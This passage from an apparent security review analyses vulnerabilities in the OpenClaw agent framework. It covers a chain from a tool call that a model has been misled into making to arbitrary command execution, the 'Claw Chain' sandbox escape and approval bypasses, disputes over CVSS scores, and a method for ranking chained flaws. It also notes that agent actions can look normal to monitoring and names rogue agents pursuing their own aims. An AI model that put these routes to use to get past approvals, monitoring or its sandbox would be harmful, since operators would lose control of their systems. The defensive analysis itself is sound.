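The flaws that needed a model were rare, but 51.2% of the 41 were critical, a larger share than in any group Ma and colleagues compared them with. Most involved a program running code or a query that the model had written. A reviewer who divided their time according to the advisory counts would spend about 2% of it on the context window, which would be too little for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

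The evidence supports a narrower claim than Suwansathit and colleagues make. The flaws in agent frameworks are mostly familiar coding mistakes, but the model gives outsiders a new way to reach them. The model also poses a risk that will remain after developers fix every flaw in the advisories.

### The gateway chain

Suwansathit and colleagues describe a chain of flaws in OpenClaw that led from one tool call to running any command on the user's machine. OpenClaw lacked three checks.

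| Missing check | What happened without it | Test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination of a connection | A tool call could name any address as the gateway, and OpenClaw would connect to it | Name the reviewer's listening server as the gateway | Allow only the local gateway and the remote one that the operator has configured |
| Protection of the token | OpenClaw sent the gateway's token while opening the connection, so the server at that address received it | See whether the listening server receives a marked dummy token | Send the token only to the gateway it belongs to |
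| Authority to change approval rules | Anyone with the token could rewrite the rules for running commands on a connected machine | Try to change the rules through the route that sends commands to machines | Remove rule changes from that route and require higher authority for them |

Restricting connections to the real gateway closed both the first and second gaps, because the token could no longer be sent anywhere else. A separate rule that sends each token only to its own host is still worthwhile, in case another tool accepts an unchecked address.

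The researchers call this an unauthenticated attack. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), which describes the unrestricted destination, says the caller must have access to the affected tools, which usually only authenticated operators and trusted automation have. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a stranger can't make the tool call but may be able to mislead the model into making it. Only that step involves the model, and the three missing checks are ordinary application flaws.

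The study's conclusion describes the chained flaws as moderate on their own, but the public scores are higher. OSV rates the unrestricted destination 7.6 out of 10 (high). For the approval step, the study cites an advisory that OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) rates 9.4 (critical). The advisory describes a closely related flaw, in which a caller with valid credentials could insert approval fields into a request and skip the approval. The chain is therefore a weak example of minor flaws adding up. But OSV gives a failed connection attempt as the usual result of the destination flaw and doesn't mention the token, so a reviewer who read only that record could easily miss what the flaw made possible.

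The check on approvals was missing elsewhere too. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) describes how a client with permission to send messages but not to approve commands could still approve one by sending OpenClaw's approval command as a chat message. The gateway passed the decision on through its own privileged connection, which made it a confused deputy with no model involved. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.6.5 Authorization Bypass via Node Exec Approvals* reports another flaw in command approvals, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.6.5.

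### Claw Chain

On May 15, 2026, the data-security company Cyera published four more OpenClaw flaws that an attacker could combine. OpenClaw had already fixed them in version 2026.4.22. According to Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), the attacker first needs to run code inside the OpenShell sandbox, through a malicious plugin, prompt injection or other compromised input, and could then exploit four missing checks.

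| Missing check | What the attacker gained | CVE number | CWE | Cyera's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real location of a file when OpenClaw reads it | Files outside the sandbox | CVE-2026-44113 | 367 | 7.7 |
| What the shell will do with text inside an approved command | Environment variables, including tokens | CVE-2026-44115 | 184 | 8.8 |
| Whether a local program belongs to the owner | Control of the gateway's settings and scheduled jobs | CVE-2026-44118 | 290 | 7.8 |
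| The real location of a file when OpenClaw writes to it | A lasting change to files on the host | CVE-2026-44112 | 367 | 9.6 |

Both file flaws were race conditions. OpenClaw checked that a path was inside the permitted folder and then opened it, but between those steps an attacker could replace the file with a link to somewhere outside it. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) explains that OpenClaw now opens the file first and checks it before returning its contents. For writes, it checks the real target and rejects unsafe links.

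The ownership flaw resembled the earlier one in which clients declared their own scopes. A program on the same machine could claim in its request to be acting for the owner, and OpenClaw accepted the claim. According to Corgea, OpenClaw now issues separate tokens to owners and non-owners and uses only the token to determine whether a request comes from the owner.

The command flaw belongs to a family that Suwansathit and colleagues trace to the assumption that a filter can tell what a command will do from its text. OpenClaw fixed three other flaws with this cause over three days in February. The filter misread line breaks, didn't recognise a program that can act as many different programs, and failed to match abbreviated option names. Cyera describes the April flaw as a leak of environment variables, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-44115* (2026) states that it also allowed unapproved commands. A safer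 design starts one named program with a fixed list of arguments and no shell, so there is no command text for a filter to misread.

None of the four missing checks depends on a model, but a misled model is one way to get the attacker's code into the sandbox. Cyera adds that each step can look like normal agent behaviour to monitoring tools. That seems likely because agents routinely read files and run commands, although Cyera sells products that watch for such activity.

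The Claw Chain flaws form only a partial chain. Cyera describes using three of them in parallel from the same starting point, so if one is fixed, the attacker can still use the others. In the gateway chain, each step supplied what the next one needed, so adding any one of the checks would have broken it. For Claw Chain, the operator has to install the complete update and should replace any token that the agent's processes could read before the update.

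### One flaw with scores from 5.3 to 9.6

Advisories rank flaws by CVSS scores, which a formula calculates from answers to questions about the attack. The answers for CVE-2026-44112, the write flaw in Claw Chain, changed within days. OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, gives the flaw 5.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) also listed 6.0 when it appeared on May 6. A week later, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) listed 9.6 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.4 under CVSS 4.0.

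The code was the same throughout. Under version 3.1, three answers account for the entire difference, and changing them one at a time in the formula shows the effect of each.

| Answer changed | Score |
|---|---|
| The project's original answers | 5.3 |
| The attack is easy, not hard | 6.5 |
| It can also stop the system from working | 8.1 |
| Its effects reach beyond the vulnerable component | 9.6 |

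The project can reasonably rate a race as hard to win, although code in the sandbox may be able to try repeatedly. VulnCheck's ratings of the effects are better supported, because the flaw lets an attacker write outside the sandbox. Combining the project's rating for difficulty with VulnCheck's ratings for the effects gives a score of 8.2.

Severity scores also depend on whom the project trusts. Mondoo's *GHSA-ccg8-46r6-9qgj* reproduces an advisory for a flaw that let a command run without a fresh approval. OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw medium because they trust everyone who has authenticated to the gateway. A team that doesn't trust all of those users has reason to rate it higher.

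### Ranking findings by where they lead

A CVSS base score describes one flaw and doesn't add up what an attacker could do with several. The reviewer can rank combinations by recording two things for each finding f: the authority an attacker needs beforehand, N_f, and the authority the attacker gains, G_f. Let A be the authority an attacker has at the start. The reviewer looks for every finding whose requirements A already meets and adds what it gives:

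A_next = A ∪ G_f, for every f with N_f ⊆ A

The reviewer repeats this until nothing new appears, then compares the result with that party's row in the table of parties and resources. For a stranger whose email the assistant reads, A begins with the ability to influence a tool call, which the reviewer should assume even if every attempt to do so failed in testing.

| Finding in the gateway chain | Needs | Gives |
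|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted destination | Influence over a tool call | A connection to the attacker's server |
| Token sent to any destination | A connection to the attacker's server | The gateway's token |
| Changeable approval rules | The gateway's token | Any command on the connected machine |

The stranger's row has "Nothing" in the shell column, but this combination lets a stranger run any command, so it goes to the top of the list whatever the separate scores are. The reviewer then removes one finding at a time and repeats the calculation. Removing any of the three breaks this path. But someone could get the gateway's token another way, such as from a backup, so the approval rules still need fixing after the destination check is in place.

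Some advisories describe such combinations themselves. The advisory about OpenClaw clients automatically approving risky tools also covers a web address on the gateway for calling tools. According to GitLab, that address allowed calls to tools that start and message other agent sessions, and the two problems together could do much more damage. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes another case in which several OpenClaw server settings together let an attacker take control of the whole machine after one click on a link.

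If two paths lead to equal damage, the reviewer should prioritize the one that more people can start. A gateway open to the internet therefore ranks above one that only the operator's computer can reach. The operator can check whether a gateway is exposed by trying to connect to it from outside. Published counts of exposed gateways don't help with this check. Cyera quotes about 65,000 public OpenClaw servers from one search engine and 180,000 from another, while *ASTELD* gives more than 500,000.

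After a repair, the reviewer should repeat both the attack and the agent's normal task. When Ma and colleagues had AI coding agents repair the vulnerabilities in their collection, on average 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. The agents also did worse on flaws that needed a model than on conventional ones.

### Lessons from browser extensions and Android apps

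People installed third-party code with access to private data long before agents had skills. Browser extensions and Android apps are the closest precedents. Suwansathit and colleagues refer to them indirectly when they recommend that ClawHub review skills the way an app store reviews apps.

| Practice | How it works for extensions and apps | Does it carry over to skills? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared permissions | The author lists them, and the browser or Android refuses the rest | Yes, if the framework enforces the list |
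| Separate processes | Android runs each app under its own user account, away from other apps' files | Yes for scripts, but not for instructions |
| Consent to wider access | Chrome disables an extension whose update needs new permissions with a warning, until the user accepts them | Yes, but a skill can change its behaviour without needing a new permission |
| Signed packages | Android normally accepts an update only if it is signed with the same developer's key | Yes, against tampering |
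| Store review | The store checks a package before publishing it | Partly, because a skill can refer to a page that changes later |

The study also recommends signing, but that would not have stopped the yahoofinance skill, because the attacker published it and could have signed it.

The hardest practice to transfer to agents is giving each program its own permissions. When an Android app requests the phone's location, Android can identify the app. An agent's skills, however, share one context window and one set of tools. If a weather skill's text leads the agent to open the mailbox, the framework can identify only the agent as the source of the request, and the agent may have permission to read mail for a different skill. Loading only one skill per session would make each request traceable to a skill, but it would rule out tasks that need several.

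Separate permissions have limits on Android too, where the settings app could become a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged one tricks into misusing its authority. An agent resembles that app, except that anyone who can get text in front of it can send it requests. A permission system also does little if programs usually request full access. A browser extension with permission to read and change every website, for example, has nearly as much ambient authority as an agent with a shell.

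### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

CWE numbers describe mistakes in code, but a reviewer who reports to an operator also needs to describe what the agent might do. In December 2025, OWASP published a list of ten such risks, separate from its later list for skills. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the categories, most with an example from a real system. Nearly all the categories match something a permission review can find.

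| OWASP category | Matching case |
|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | The invitation that has the assistant forward mail |
| ASI02, tool misuse | An injected instruction that uses an email skill's own permission to send |
| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | The tablet's token that could obtain administrator rights |
| ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The yahoofinance skill |
| ASI05, unexpected code execution | The package name that ran a command in Amazon's sandbox |
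| ASI06, memory and context poisoning | A web page whose script changed OpenClaw's standing instructions |
| ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | Messages between agents that OpenClaw recorded as the user's |
| ASI08, cascading failures | Cline's bug-report job, which could affect its release job |
| ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation | An approval prompt that names the wrong file |
| ASI10, rogue agents | None, because this concerns an agent that pursues aims of its own |

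The categories overlap. The email skill's case is also a goal hijack, and the problem with the tablet's token doesn't depend on an agent. Shifat and colleagues found the same overlap when they labelled 100 advisories using OWASP's older list for language-model applications, and 37% needed more than one label. Supply-chain risks applied to 44% of the advisories, excessive agency to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. The standard advisory format had no field for the model's part in an attack, so the researchers had to work it out from the descriptions.

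Many of these risks arise from familiar mistakes. The advisory counts suggest a less dramatic change, at least in the code, than Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe when they write that security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions. Each finding should therefore have a CWE number, so the framework's developers know what to repair, and an OWASP category, so the operator knows what to restrict in the meantime. It should also note any step that needed the model.
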